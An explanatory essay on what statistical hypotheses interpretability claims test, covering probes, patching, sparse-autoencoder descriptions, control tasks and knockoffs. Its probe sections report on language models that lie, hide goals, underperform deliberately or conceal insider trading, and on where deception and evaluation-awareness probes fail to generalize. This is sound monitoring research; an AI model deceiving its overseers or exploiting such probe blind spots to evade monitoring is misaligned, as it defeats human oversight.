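# What statistical hypothesis an interpretability claim tests

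## Four meanings of "the model uses feature X"

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A training procedure sets the billions of numbers in a large language model by adjusting them until the model's answers are good, so researchers who want to know how the model reaches an answer have to examine it from the inside. They record intermediate quantities while it runs, look for patterns, and change some of the quantities to see how the output changes. They usually report the result in a short sentence, such as "the model *uses* the tone of a review," "the model *represents* the truth of a statement," or "the model *relies on* some direction in its internal numbers when it refuses a request."

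The claim that a model uses feature X could be any of four hypotheses, so the word "uses" doesn't specify which experiment would test it. The claim may mean that X and the output vary together, that X carries information no other feature carries, that a very small change in X would change the output, or that X passes a causal effect from the input to the output. A feature can satisfy some of these hypotheses and fail others.

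The mismatch between wording and experiment is common. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers on a scale from association to statements about what would have happened in a particular case. Each claim was graded once for what the method could establish and once for what the wording suggested. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording was stronger than the method. This figure is rough because language models did the grading, and they agreed only moderately about how strong a given wording was. The share fell to 47% when Joshi and colleagues recoded the claims that were too strong only because of a conventional verb or the word "the" (as in "the circuit"). They present the figure as a measure of how easily a reader could overinterpret the claims, and explicitly do not infer from it that the underlying findings are wrong.

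### Activations, interventions and features

A neural network is a chain of functions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses a small one as a running example. With u for the input, it reads:

h₁ = f₁(u),  h₂ = f₂(h₁),  y = f₃(h₂)

The input u might be a sentence in numerical form, and the output y a score for every possible next word. The quantities in between, h₁ and h₂, are activations, which are numbers or lists of numbers that the network computes while it processes an input. In a transformer, the design behind current chatbots, each layer adds its results to a running vector called the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream at any layer as the input's initial vector plus everything the components have added so far.

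The chain contains no randomness. As Asiaee stresses, the same input always gives the same activations and output scores. (A chatbot may give different replies to the same question, but only because the software draws each word at random according to the scores.) Chance enters when the inputs vary. A statement such as "this activation is usually high when the model refuses" is therefore about a collection of inputs, and it is neither true nor false until someone specifies the collection. That collection, with the frequency of each input in it, is called the input population.

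In an intervention, the experimenter runs the network on an input up to h₂, replaces part of h₂ with a chosen value, and then runs the remaining functions. Several standard techniques differ only in where that value comes from. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average or a random sample. Activation patching uses the value that the same activation takes on another input. Steering adds a chosen vector to the existing value.

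"Feature" is the most troublesome of these words. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers apply it both to things inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction in the activations, and to properties of the input, such as a curve in a picture or a positive tone in a text. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. A doorbell's ring, for example, is a vehicle whose content is that somebody is at the door, and a person can study either without the other. Joshi and colleagues list four uses of "feature" just for things inside the network: a single neuron, a direction, a node in a circuit (a subset of components that supposedly carries out some behaviour), and an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of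 a few directions from a large learned set).

Barez and colleagues go further and define a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the presence or expression of a concept. Under this definition, a direction must pass two tests, one of association and one of intervention, before it counts as a feature for, say, politeness. Joshi and colleagues instead call any subspace a feature and leave the question of whether it means anything to further evidence. The neutral usage is better for stating hypotheses because it does not presuppose the result. A feature is then whatever the claim is about, whether a property of the input or a direction or coordinate in the activations, and the person making the claim has to say which.

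### What a claim has to name

Statisticians test a claim that a relation exists by checking whether the data are compatible with a null hypothesis, a precise statement that the relation is absent. The null hypothesis is about an estimand, which Joshi and colleagues define as the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. In a drug trial, the estimand might be the difference in average blood pressure between a world where every adult patient takes the drug and one where none does. The null hypothesis is that this difference is zero. It can't be tested unless both the outcome, blood pressure, and the population, adult patients, are specified.

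A claim about a network is incomplete until it specifies the feature, the response, the input population and the supposed relation between the feature and the response.

The response variable is easy to overlook because it could naturally be either the true state of the world or the model's own output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how much the two can differ. They asked three open language models about 1,700 factual questions (who is married to whom, who wrote which book) and sampled 1,000 answers per question. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input, to predict whether a proposed answer was correct. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. For those questions, the activations are clearly informative if the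 response variable is the truth, but the same claim has no support if the response variable is the model's sampled answers, because the correct answer never appears among them.

The population of prompts matters just as much. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones, partly because averaging a probe's score over every word dilutes the effect of one harmful paragraph in a long, otherwise harmless document. They did better with designs that pick out the highest-scoring word or passage. So "the probe detects malicious requests" could be true for short prompts and false for long ones, even with the same model and probe.

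An older case shows that a feature's apparent meaning can change with the population of inputs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examines a neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model. The sentences that activated the neuron most strongly in one dataset shared a theme. In the same unmodified model, the top sentences from a second dataset shared a different theme, and a collection of books suggested a third. A researcher who had used only one dataset would have reported its theme as what the neuron encodes, without qualification.

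An example from Joshi and colleagues distinguishes several relations that "uses" could describe. Suppose that certain activations h tend to differ between the prompts a chatbot refuses and the prompts it answers. This evidence shows only that one can decode refusal from h. If an experimenter then overwrites h and the refusal rate over a set of prompts changes, intervening on h affects that rate, at least under the tested conditions. This does not establish that h is *the* refusal mechanism. Somebody investigating an actual failure may want to know whether a different value of h would have produced a refusal on the one prompt where the model gave harmful help. The refusal rate over a thousand other prompts is not enough to determine this.

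Philosophical accounts of representation do not automatically supply the missing relation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion by Harding, under which a system represents a property only if it uses the information that its activations carry about the property to perform some task. Tying the claim to a task helps to settle the response and the inputs. But the criterion still contains the word "uses", which Harding then has to explain in terms of probes and other techniques.

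Claiming a causal relation also requires assumptions, for instance that patching a component does not activate another pathway that is normally dormant. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of ten interpretability papers, and two further coders found none among thirty. This evidence is limited because the samples were small and hand-picked, and the coders of the thirty worked from titles and abstracts, which would not show whether a paper had such a section.

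### The four null hypotheses

X denotes the feature in question, W all the other features on the analyst's list, Y the response, and u one particular input. When the response is the model's own output, Y is a function f of the activations, so Y = f(X, W). Each meaning of "uses" has its own null hypothesis.

| Relation | Null hypothesis | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal dependence | Y ⊥ X | The response has the same distribution whatever value X takes. |
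| Conditional dependence | Y ⊥ X ∣ W | Among inputs that agree on all the other features, the response has the same distribution whatever value X takes. |
| Local sensitivity | ∂f/∂X = 0 at u | At this input, the output has zero rate of change in X. |
| Causal mediation | Y(u, X := x′) = Y(u) for every x′ | Setting X to another value, and letting the rest of the network run on, leaves the output as it was. |

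The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) provides the original list, for machine learning in general, which is used here with small changes. Very roughly, probes address the marginal null, comparisons that control for other features address the conditional null, gradients address the local null, and patching or ablation addresses the causal null.

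The four statements concern either a population of inputs or the function f. Marginal and conditional independence are properties of a population, so they can appear or vanish when the mix of inputs changes, even if the network stays the same. The derivative is a property of f at a single point and doesn't depend on which other inputs occur. The causal null is also about f, but it compares points that may be far apart and covers every replacement value x′. One value that changes the output is enough to refute it, but seeing no change at one value leaves the others untested.

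The conditional null in the table depends on what W contains, so adding a feature to W can make another feature redundant. Mediation strictly requires two effects, that of the input on the feature and that of the feature on the output, and the causal null in the table concerns only the second. An activation that had the same value on every input might still change the output when an experimenter overwrote it, but it would transmit no information about the input. In the example that follows, every activation varies with the input, so only the effect on the output is in doubt.

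### Five activations and one output

A very small network is enough to pull all four readings apart. Let Z, C, D and E be four properties of an input, each of which takes the value +1 or −1 like the toss of a fair coin, independently of the rest. There are sixteen kinds of input, all equally likely. The network computes five activations:

a = Z,  b = Z,  c = C,  d = D,  e = 3E

and from them the output

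y = a + c·d + clip(e, −1, 1).

The function clip leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and replaces any number outside that range with the nearer endpoint. Since e is always 3 or −3, the clipped value is always 1 or −1. The formula for y does not contain b.

The activation b is a copy of a, as can happen when a network stores the same information in two places. The product c·d is an interaction. For example, c might record whether a review contains "good" or "bad", and d whether "not" comes before that word, so you need both to determine the review's tone. The activation e is saturated, meaning it lies so far along a flat part of the function that small changes to it have no effect.

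The response in the table is the model's own output y, and the population is the sixteen equally likely kinds of input.

| Activation | Marginal dependence | Conditional dependence, given the other four | Derivative of y | Size of the change in y on patching in the opposite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | 1 | 2 |
| b | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| c | no | yes | +1 or −1 | 2 |
| d | no | yes | +1 or −1 | 2 |
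| e | yes | yes | 0 | 2 |

The marginal column follows from the fact that the output y is the sum of three independent fair coins, Z, C·D and E. It takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Knowing that a = 1 shifts the average of y from 0 to 1, and knowing that a = −1 shifts it to −1. The same is true of b, which always equals a, and of the sign of e. All three have a correlation of about 0.58 with the output. Knowing c doesn't change the distribution of y, because c·d equals D if c = 1 and −D if c = −1, and both are fair coins.

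Now suppose the analyst already knows the other four activations before learning each one. Learning a or b then adds nothing, because each can be inferred from the other. Although a appears in the formula and b does not, the two are equal on every input in the population, so observation can't distinguish them. If the analyst drops b from the list, a becomes informative. The activation c is uninformative alone, but it is informative here because it determines the sign of the product once d is known. The activation e is also informative, because E can't be inferred from the other four.

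The derivative with respect to a is 1 everywhere, and with respect to b it is 0. With respect to c, it equals the current value of d, which is 1 or −1. With respect to e, it is 0 at every input in the population, because both 3 and −3 lie on the flat part of clip.

For the last column, take the input with Z = 1, C = 1, D = −1 and E = 1. The activations are a = 1, b = 1, c = 1, d = −1 and e = 3, and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Patching in a = −1 gives −1. Patching in b = −1 still gives 1. Patching in c = −1 changes the product cd from −1 to 1 and gives 3, and patching in e = −3 gives −1. The corresponding patches change the output by the same absolute amounts on the other fifteen inputs.

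No two columns agree on every activation. The conditional and causal columns differ only on a, the activation with a spare copy, and the derivative and causal columns differ only on e, the saturated activation. The marginal column matches the others much less often, agreeing with the causal column only on a and e, the conditional column only on e, and the derivative column only on a. An analyst who substituted one measure for another would be wrong about at least one activation and could not detect the error from the chosen measure's data.

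The results in the causal column also depend on the replacement value. Moving e from 3 to 2 does not change the output, setting it to 0 changes the output by 1, and setting it to −3 changes it by 2. A researcher who tried only small changes to e would correctly report that they had no effect, but that finding would not hold for larger changes.

The choice of response variable matters here too. Suppose C is the true answer to some question about the input. The activation c then predicts the true answer perfectly, but the output y, taken by itself, carries no information about it. A report that "the model has the answer" would hold with the true answer as the response variable but fail with the output, much as in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues.

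### Population effects and per-input effects

Patching in the opposite value of c changes the output on all sixteen inputs, but the average effect of setting c is zero. Setting c to 1 instead of −1 raises y by 2 when d = 1 and lowers it by 2 when d = −1, and the two cases are equally common. An experimenter who forced c to 1 on every input, then to −1 on every input, would find the same mean output both times.

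The causal reading has two versions. In the per-input version, changing the feature would have changed the output for this input. In the population version, it would have changed the average output over a stated population. The versions agree for a and e. They give opposite answers for c, and the population answer for c also depends on the share p of inputs that have D = 1. The average effect of setting c to 1 instead of −1 is 2(2p − 1), which is 0 at p = 1/2, 1 at p = 3/4, and 2 when every input has D = 1. In the reviews, the word "good" has no average effect on the model's verdict if half of the reviews put "not" in front of it, and a large effect if hardly any do.

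Statisticians drew this distinction long before interpretability research began. Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, contrasts two null hypotheses for randomised experiments: Jerzy Neyman's, that the average effect is zero, and Ronald Fisher's, that the effect on every individual is zero. Fisher's null implies Neyman's, but the reverse does not hold. For example, c has an average effect of zero but a nonzero effect on every input. According to *A Closer Look at Testing the "No-Treatment-Effect" Hypothesis in a Comparative Experiment* (2015), Neyman saw less practical use in detecting effects on single units when their average was zero. That makes sense for a farmer who has to fertilise a whole field, and who gains nothing if the fertiliser helps half of the plots as much as it harms the rest. It makes less sense for someone who wants to know how a network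 computes its output, since c is as much a part of the computation as a is.

Comparing whole distributions of the output does not show an effect of c either. Raskutti and colleagues define their causal null as no change in that distribution, and c satisfies it because y takes its four values with the same frequencies whether the experimenter sets c to 1 or to −1. In their own simulations, however, they list the inputs of a similar parity function as causally relevant.

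An experimenter can run a network twice on the same input, once unchanged and once with c overwritten. Nothing else varies, so the difference between the outputs is the effect on that input. Experiments on fields and patients can't measure individual effects this way, because a patient, for example, can't both receive a drug and go without it at the same moment. Ding's paradox is that, in real experiments, the standard tests can reject the null that the average effect is zero yet fail to reject the stricter null that the effect is zero for everyone. With a network, a single input whose output changes refutes the stricter null, but confirming that null would require testing every input.

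Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic when the experimenter can identify an activation and replace it with a definite value, since running the model again with that value supplies the missing outcome. Their worry is more justified when the claim concerns a concept such as honesty, which nobody knows how to change in isolation. It is also more justified when the claim is that a component was necessary, since testing that requires specifying what else stays fixed.

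In practice, researchers report averages. Asiaee proposes writing every such result as the mean of a score over a declared population of inputs and a declared distribution of interventions. The choice of score alone can reverse the conclusion about c, since the mean signed change in y is 0 but the mean absolute change is 2. The distribution of interventions also matters. If the experimenter patches in the value of c from a randomly chosen other input, instead of the opposite value, half of the replacements change nothing and the mean absolute change drops to 1. If the experimenter reverses both c and d, the two sign changes cancel and the output never changes. Asiaee makes the same point about experiments that swap a random selection of internal coordinates. Swapping each coordinate with probability 0.1 tests a different claim from swapping each with probability 0.5, even when the network,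 the inputs and the score are identical.

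## Marginal dependence: the feature can be read from the activations

Marginal dependence is the easiest of the four relations to test. A researcher runs the network as usual, records some activations, and checks whether they predict a label, such as whether the model's reply was a lie. The researcher doesn't intervene on the network, so they don't have to justify a choice of replacement value. They can also hold back some examples and test the prediction on those, to catch patterns that arose by chance in the original sample.

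For some purposes, marginal dependence is enough. A falling barometer is a good reason to bring the boats in, even though it has no effect on the storm. A company that wants an alarm for when its chatbot lies needs only a number, computed from the activations, that tends to be higher for lies than for other replies in the conversations the chatbot actually has. The alarm can work even if the number plays no part in producing the lies.

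The harder problem is to know what the number predicts, and over which inputs.

### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe takes the list of activations h at one place in the network and computes a score

s = w·h + b,

where w contains one weight per activation and b is a constant. Researchers usually fit w and b by logistic regression, which converts each score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels of the training examples as closely as possible. A simpler method sets w to the average activations of the positive examples minus the average activations of the negative ones.

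The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two lies score 3 and 1, and two honest replies score 2 and 0. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means the ranking is perfect, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 0 means every pair is in the wrong order.

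If the label is independent of the activations, every probe has an AUROC of 0.5 on new examples, apart from sampling noise. A value clearly above or below 0.5 therefore refutes this marginal null. Ramdas and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, point out that analysts who check whether a classifier beats guessing are implicitly testing the null hypothesis that the two classes have the same distribution. For a two-valued label, this is equivalent to independence.

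However, an AUROC of 0.5 doesn't confirm the null. In the previous section's review example, the product c·d completely determines the tone. But every linear probe on c and d has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for tone, because no weighted sum of the two separates the cases where they agree from the cases where they differ. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) notes that tests designed for independence may be more powerful than the general approach.

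A study of evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell a test from real use) shows the whole procedure. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) computed average differences between "testing" and "deployment" activations in Llama-3.3-70B. The probe they selected had an AUROC of 0.816 on a separate benchmark. A random direction reached 0.517, prompt length 0.584, and the number of special characters 0.598, so neither prompt length nor special characters alone could have produced the result. The 0.816 is slightly inflated because the researchers trained probes at all 80 layers and picked the best one using the same benchmark. The probe also separated test prompts from ordinary user requests in several other datasets.

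### Deception probes

The best-known probes for deception come from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses their method. The experimenter instructs the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then inserts a simple, prewritten factual statement as the model's reply. Logistic regression is trained to predict from the activations which instruction was given. The training data leaves out activations from the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reply, so that the probe can't simply detect whether the finished statement is true. After "The blue whale is the...", for example, the statement could still turn out true or false.

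Probes of this kind transferred surprisingly well. The original probe scored above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests, but it sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

Natarajan and colleagues then tried the default instructions on ten deception datasets with a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The average AUROC was 0.689. On one set of questions from MASK, a benchmark in which models are pressured to contradict what they know, it was 0.374, worse than guessing. When they trained a new probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The dependence between activations and deception was therefore close to perfect within almost every dataset, but the direction that the default probe had learned did not carry over.

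Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair used in training explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. Matching the instructions to the type of deception raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but this is an upper bound because Natarajan and colleagues tried all the probes on each dataset and reported the best.

Later probe designs read more of the activations. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes on models that were deliberately given hidden goals and that lie about them. Its probe reads six layers and every token of the last question and answer, and it separated lies from honest answers to control questions with a median AUROC of 0.94. An earlier design by Cooney and colleagues (2026), which reads one token in one layer, had reached 0.75. Ordinary single-layer probes in the newer study had medians between 0.74 and 0.86 at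 the deeper layers. A mediocre score may therefore mean only that the probe read too few layers or tokens. The comparison covers only lies whose motive was visible in the model's written reasoning, and a monitor would also have to catch lies without a visible motive.

### Descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features

To train a probe, researchers choose a label and then find a direction that predicts it. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start with a direction from the learned dictionary and typically label it by collecting the texts on which the feature is most active and writing down what those texts have in common.

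Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) automated both this step and the check on it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They gave a language model 40 short excerpts on which a feature was active and prompted it to describe the feature. In detection, a scoring model sees the description but not the activations, and predicts which excerpts in a mixed set activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, some words in the excerpts are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, an older method, the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. Detection cost an estimated $588 per 100,000 features with an open model as the scorer.

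All of these scores test whether the feature's activation is independent of the property of the text that the description specifies. Paulo and colleagues call them "correlational", and Joshi and colleagues place them on the same associational level as probes. Because the response variable is a property of the text, a high score doesn't show what the feature does to the output. Activating one feature made the model produce words related to reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6, slightly better than guessing. Across the features Paulo and colleagues examined, fuzzing scores had a slight negative correlation with scores for how well a description predicted the effect of an intervention.

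The choice of texts affects these results both when the description is written and when it is tested. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples tend to be too narrow. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), 85% of the texts that the scorer flagged did activate the feature, but the scorer found only 64% of the activating texts because the descriptions left out the weaker cases. Random texts on which the feature is inactive are easy to reject, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds excerpts on which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active.

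A description can score well on a balanced test and still be wrong about nearly all the ordinary text it flags. If a test uses equal numbers of active and inactive texts, a description with the 85% and 64% just given wrongly flags about 11% of the inactive texts. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical SAE feature is active in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand of the passages flagged in ordinary text would activate the feature. The AUROC would not show this, since it compares one positive with one negative and does not depend on how common each is.

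People also easily find themes in lists of top examples. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, annotators looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or a randomly chosen direction. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 82% of the lists for random directions, compared with 14% of the lists of randomly drawn sentences. The neuron described in the previous section was typical, since neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

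### Control tasks

The probe may also learn to compute the property itself. If the activations preserve the input completely, every property of the input is statistically dependent on them, and a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn to predict any of these properties. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how far this is happening.

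They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with parts of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on). For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "run" might always have tag 17. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

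| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3% is poor evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which helps with both tasks.

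*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. Its own method, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe even though another comparison had suggested the opposite. The objection seems right given Hewitt and Liang's own explanation of the layers, since random tags are a function of word identity, which is in the activations. Selectivity is better understood as a comparison between two things that a probe can read.

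A probe that predicts parts of speech by recognising words has still found a dependence, so the marginal null is still rejected. Control tasks matter when the claim is more specific, for instance that the activations carry grammatical information beyond the identity of the word. Researchers now design controls to test specific alternative explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will recover the right answer. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

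### Two labels that coincide

Control tasks can't rule out an alternative explanation that makes the same predictions on all the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) constructs such a case. A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, and which letter stands for which bit changes on every trial.

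Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the true bit on ally trials only, where the model is truthful. On those trials, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are the same. A probe for the prescribed answer would have identical training data, so it would be the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. It resembles the small network in the previous section, except that the two things that are always equal are labels rather than activations.

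On rival trials, the labels are opposites. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, and s₀ its score on one whose true bit is 0. Then

AUROC for the true bit = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀),

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀).

A probe's score as a truth probe and its score as a prescribed-answer probe add up to 1 whatever the network does. A probe that scores 0.01 on the first therefore scores 0.99 on the second, and the training data give no reason to prefer either name.

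Jayabahu compared probes trained on ally trials with probes trained on a mixture of ally and rival trials, using the same activations. The table gives the last-layer AUROC for the true bit on held-out rival trials. Some of the models learned the game through rewards, and others were instructed to deceive rivals.

| Model | Share of rival trials answered falsely | Trained on ally trials | Trained on both |
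|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 1.000 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 0.797 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 0.465 | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 0.535 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The 1.000 shows that a linear probe could still read the true bit, although the 0.006 alone might suggest that training had taught Gemma to hide the truth or stop representing it. The mixed probe also isn't just the ally probe with its sign reversed, which would give a cosine of −1 between the two directions. In four of the rewarded models, the cosine at the last layer was between 0.53 and 0.59.

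The comparison is not quite fair to the ally probe, because the mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally probe about 350. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. The experiment shows that the bit was readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The mixed probe also needs labelled examples of deception, which a monitor's developers may not have if they have never caught the model lying.

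Because the prompt states the bit, the probe might also be reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu tested this by making the model work out the bit from a comparison of two quantities. In an instructed Gemma model, the mixed probe did no better than guessing up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, the probe could read it by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying, but this model lied to rivals on only about half of the trials, so the test does not cover the models that lie most reliably.

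Training a new probe for each condition can also produce misleading differences between conditions. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 15 differently worded instructions about rivals. Probes trained afresh on the ally trials for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, as though some wordings had reversed true and false. A single probe trained on one wording and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. For one wording, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials, so accuracy on ally trials did not reveal the difference. Freezing is not always better, though. When the model had to infer the bit, mixed probes trained on stated bits and then frozen scored as low as 0.282, while refitted ones reached 1.000.

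Jayabahu also tested whether adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations could change the answers. In the rewarded Gemma model, this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation vector. The same kind of direction shifted some answers in an instructed Gemma model and, at a higher steering strength, in a rewarded Qwen model. The bit was perfectly readable in all three models, so readability did not predict the effect of steering.

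A marginal claim is therefore relative to both a population of inputs and the labels that vary separately within it. "The truth can be read from the last layer" and "the prescribed answer can be read from the last layer" are the same claim about ally trials, however many are run. They become different claims once the population includes rivals.

The point applies to deception probes that learn from pairs of instructions, although Jayabahu does not claim that it explains the 0.374 on MASK. Their training label is whether the prompt asked for deception, while a monitor's purpose is to detect whether the model deceived. Suppose that a model answers the same questions under both instructions, and that it lies at rate h under the honest instruction and rate d under the deceptive one. The two labels then agree on a share

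½[(1 − h) + d]

of the trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. For a model that always obeys, h = 0 and d = 1, and the labels agree every time. For a Llama model in the same game, h was 0.118 and d was 0.688, so they agreed on 78.5% of the trials. Only the remaining 21.5%, where the model disobeyed one instruction or the other, could show which of the two labels a probe follows.

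## Conditional dependence: the feature adds what the others lack

A probe that can read a property from one activation can usually also read it from any other activation strongly correlated with the first. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability among schoolchildren, because older children have bigger feet and read better. But if a teacher already knows a child's age, shoe size adds nothing. The conditional reading of "the model uses feature X" requires X to carry information about the response Y that the other features W lack.

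*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) argues that marginal tests address the wrong hypothesis when features are correlated. If a few features determine the outcome and many others are only correlated with those few, a marginal test will report all of them. It can also miss features that matter only in combination, such as c and d in the five-activation network.

A simulation by Raskutti and colleagues illustrates the advantage of testing conditional dependence. Three features determined the response, and each had a noisy near-copy that did not affect it. Ranking features by correlation gave the near-copies substantial importance. Knockoffs, a conditional method explained below, pushed the near-copies' scores towards zero and separated them from the real causes better as the sample grew.

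### Redrawing one feature

The null hypothesis is Y ⊥ X ∣ W. Candès and colleagues test it with a conditional randomisation test, which requires the analyst to know how X is distributed given W:

1. Choose a statistic T that measures how much X helps to predict Y, such as the size of its coefficient in a regression on all the features, and compute it on the real data.
2. For every example, draw a new value of X from its distribution given that example's W, without looking at Y.
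3. Compute T again with the new values, and repeat the whole draw K times.
4. Compute p = (1 + the number of repeats in which T was at least as large as the original) / (K + 1).

For the schoolchildren, this means giving each child a shoe size drawn at random from children of the same age. If shoe size adds no information about reading beyond age, the real sizes should predict reading no better than the random ones. If 3 of 99 random reassignments do at least as well as the real data, p is 4/100. The test is valid for any statistic and any relationship between Y and the features.

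The test needs the distribution of X given W because conditional independence can't be tested without some such assumption when W is continuous. Shah and Peters (2018) proved this in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. Their theorem implies that if a test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time under every distribution that satisfies the null, it also rejects at most 5% of the time under every distribution that violates the null. Such a test is no better at detecting conditional dependence than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

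Roughly, the difficulty is that a continuous variable has unlimited decimal places. Somebody could hide a copy of X in the far decimal places of W. X would then add no information beyond W, but no finite sample would reveal this. Tests of marginal independence avoid this problem because an analyst can always shuffle X among the examples to see what the data would look like under independence.

Shah and Peters also propose a test that predicts X from W and Y from W, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid if both predictions improve fast enough as the sample grows, but it can miss nonlinear relationships. In another of Raskutti and colleagues' simulations, it failed to detect features whose squares determined the response.

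Candès and colleagues prefer to put the assumptions on the features, because researchers often have far more data about them than about the response. This suits neural networks well, since labels are expensive but anyone with access to a model can record its activations on millions of unlabelled texts. Researchers still have to estimate a conditional distribution over hundreds or thousands of activations, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

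### Knockoffs

Repeating this test for thousands of features is slow and can produce many false positives. If 1,000 features are irrelevant and the analyst tests each at the 5% level, about 50 will appear relevant by chance. Model-X knockoffs, also from Candès and colleagues, test all the features together and control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of the selected features for which the null is true.

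A knockoff is an artificial feature paired with a real one. The analyst generates the knockoffs without looking at Y, so that swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged. The knockoff of shoe size is therefore related to age just as real shoe size is, but it contains no information about reading beyond what the real features contain.

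The analyst then fits one model that predicts Y from the real features and the knockoffs together. A simple score for feature j is

D_j = |coefficient of feature j| − |coefficient of its knockoff|.

If feature j is null, swapping it with its knockoff changes nothing except the sign of D_j, so positive and negative values are equally likely. The number of features with scores below −t is then a cautious estimate of how many null features have scores above t. The procedure finds the smallest t for which

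(1 + number of features with D_j ≤ −t) / (number with D_j ≥ t) ≤ q,

and selects every feature with D_j ≥ t. Suppose that q is 0.1, and that 40 features score above t and 3 below −t. The ratio is 4/40, so the analyst can select all 40. Because of the added 1, a target of 0.1 always yields either no features or at least ten.

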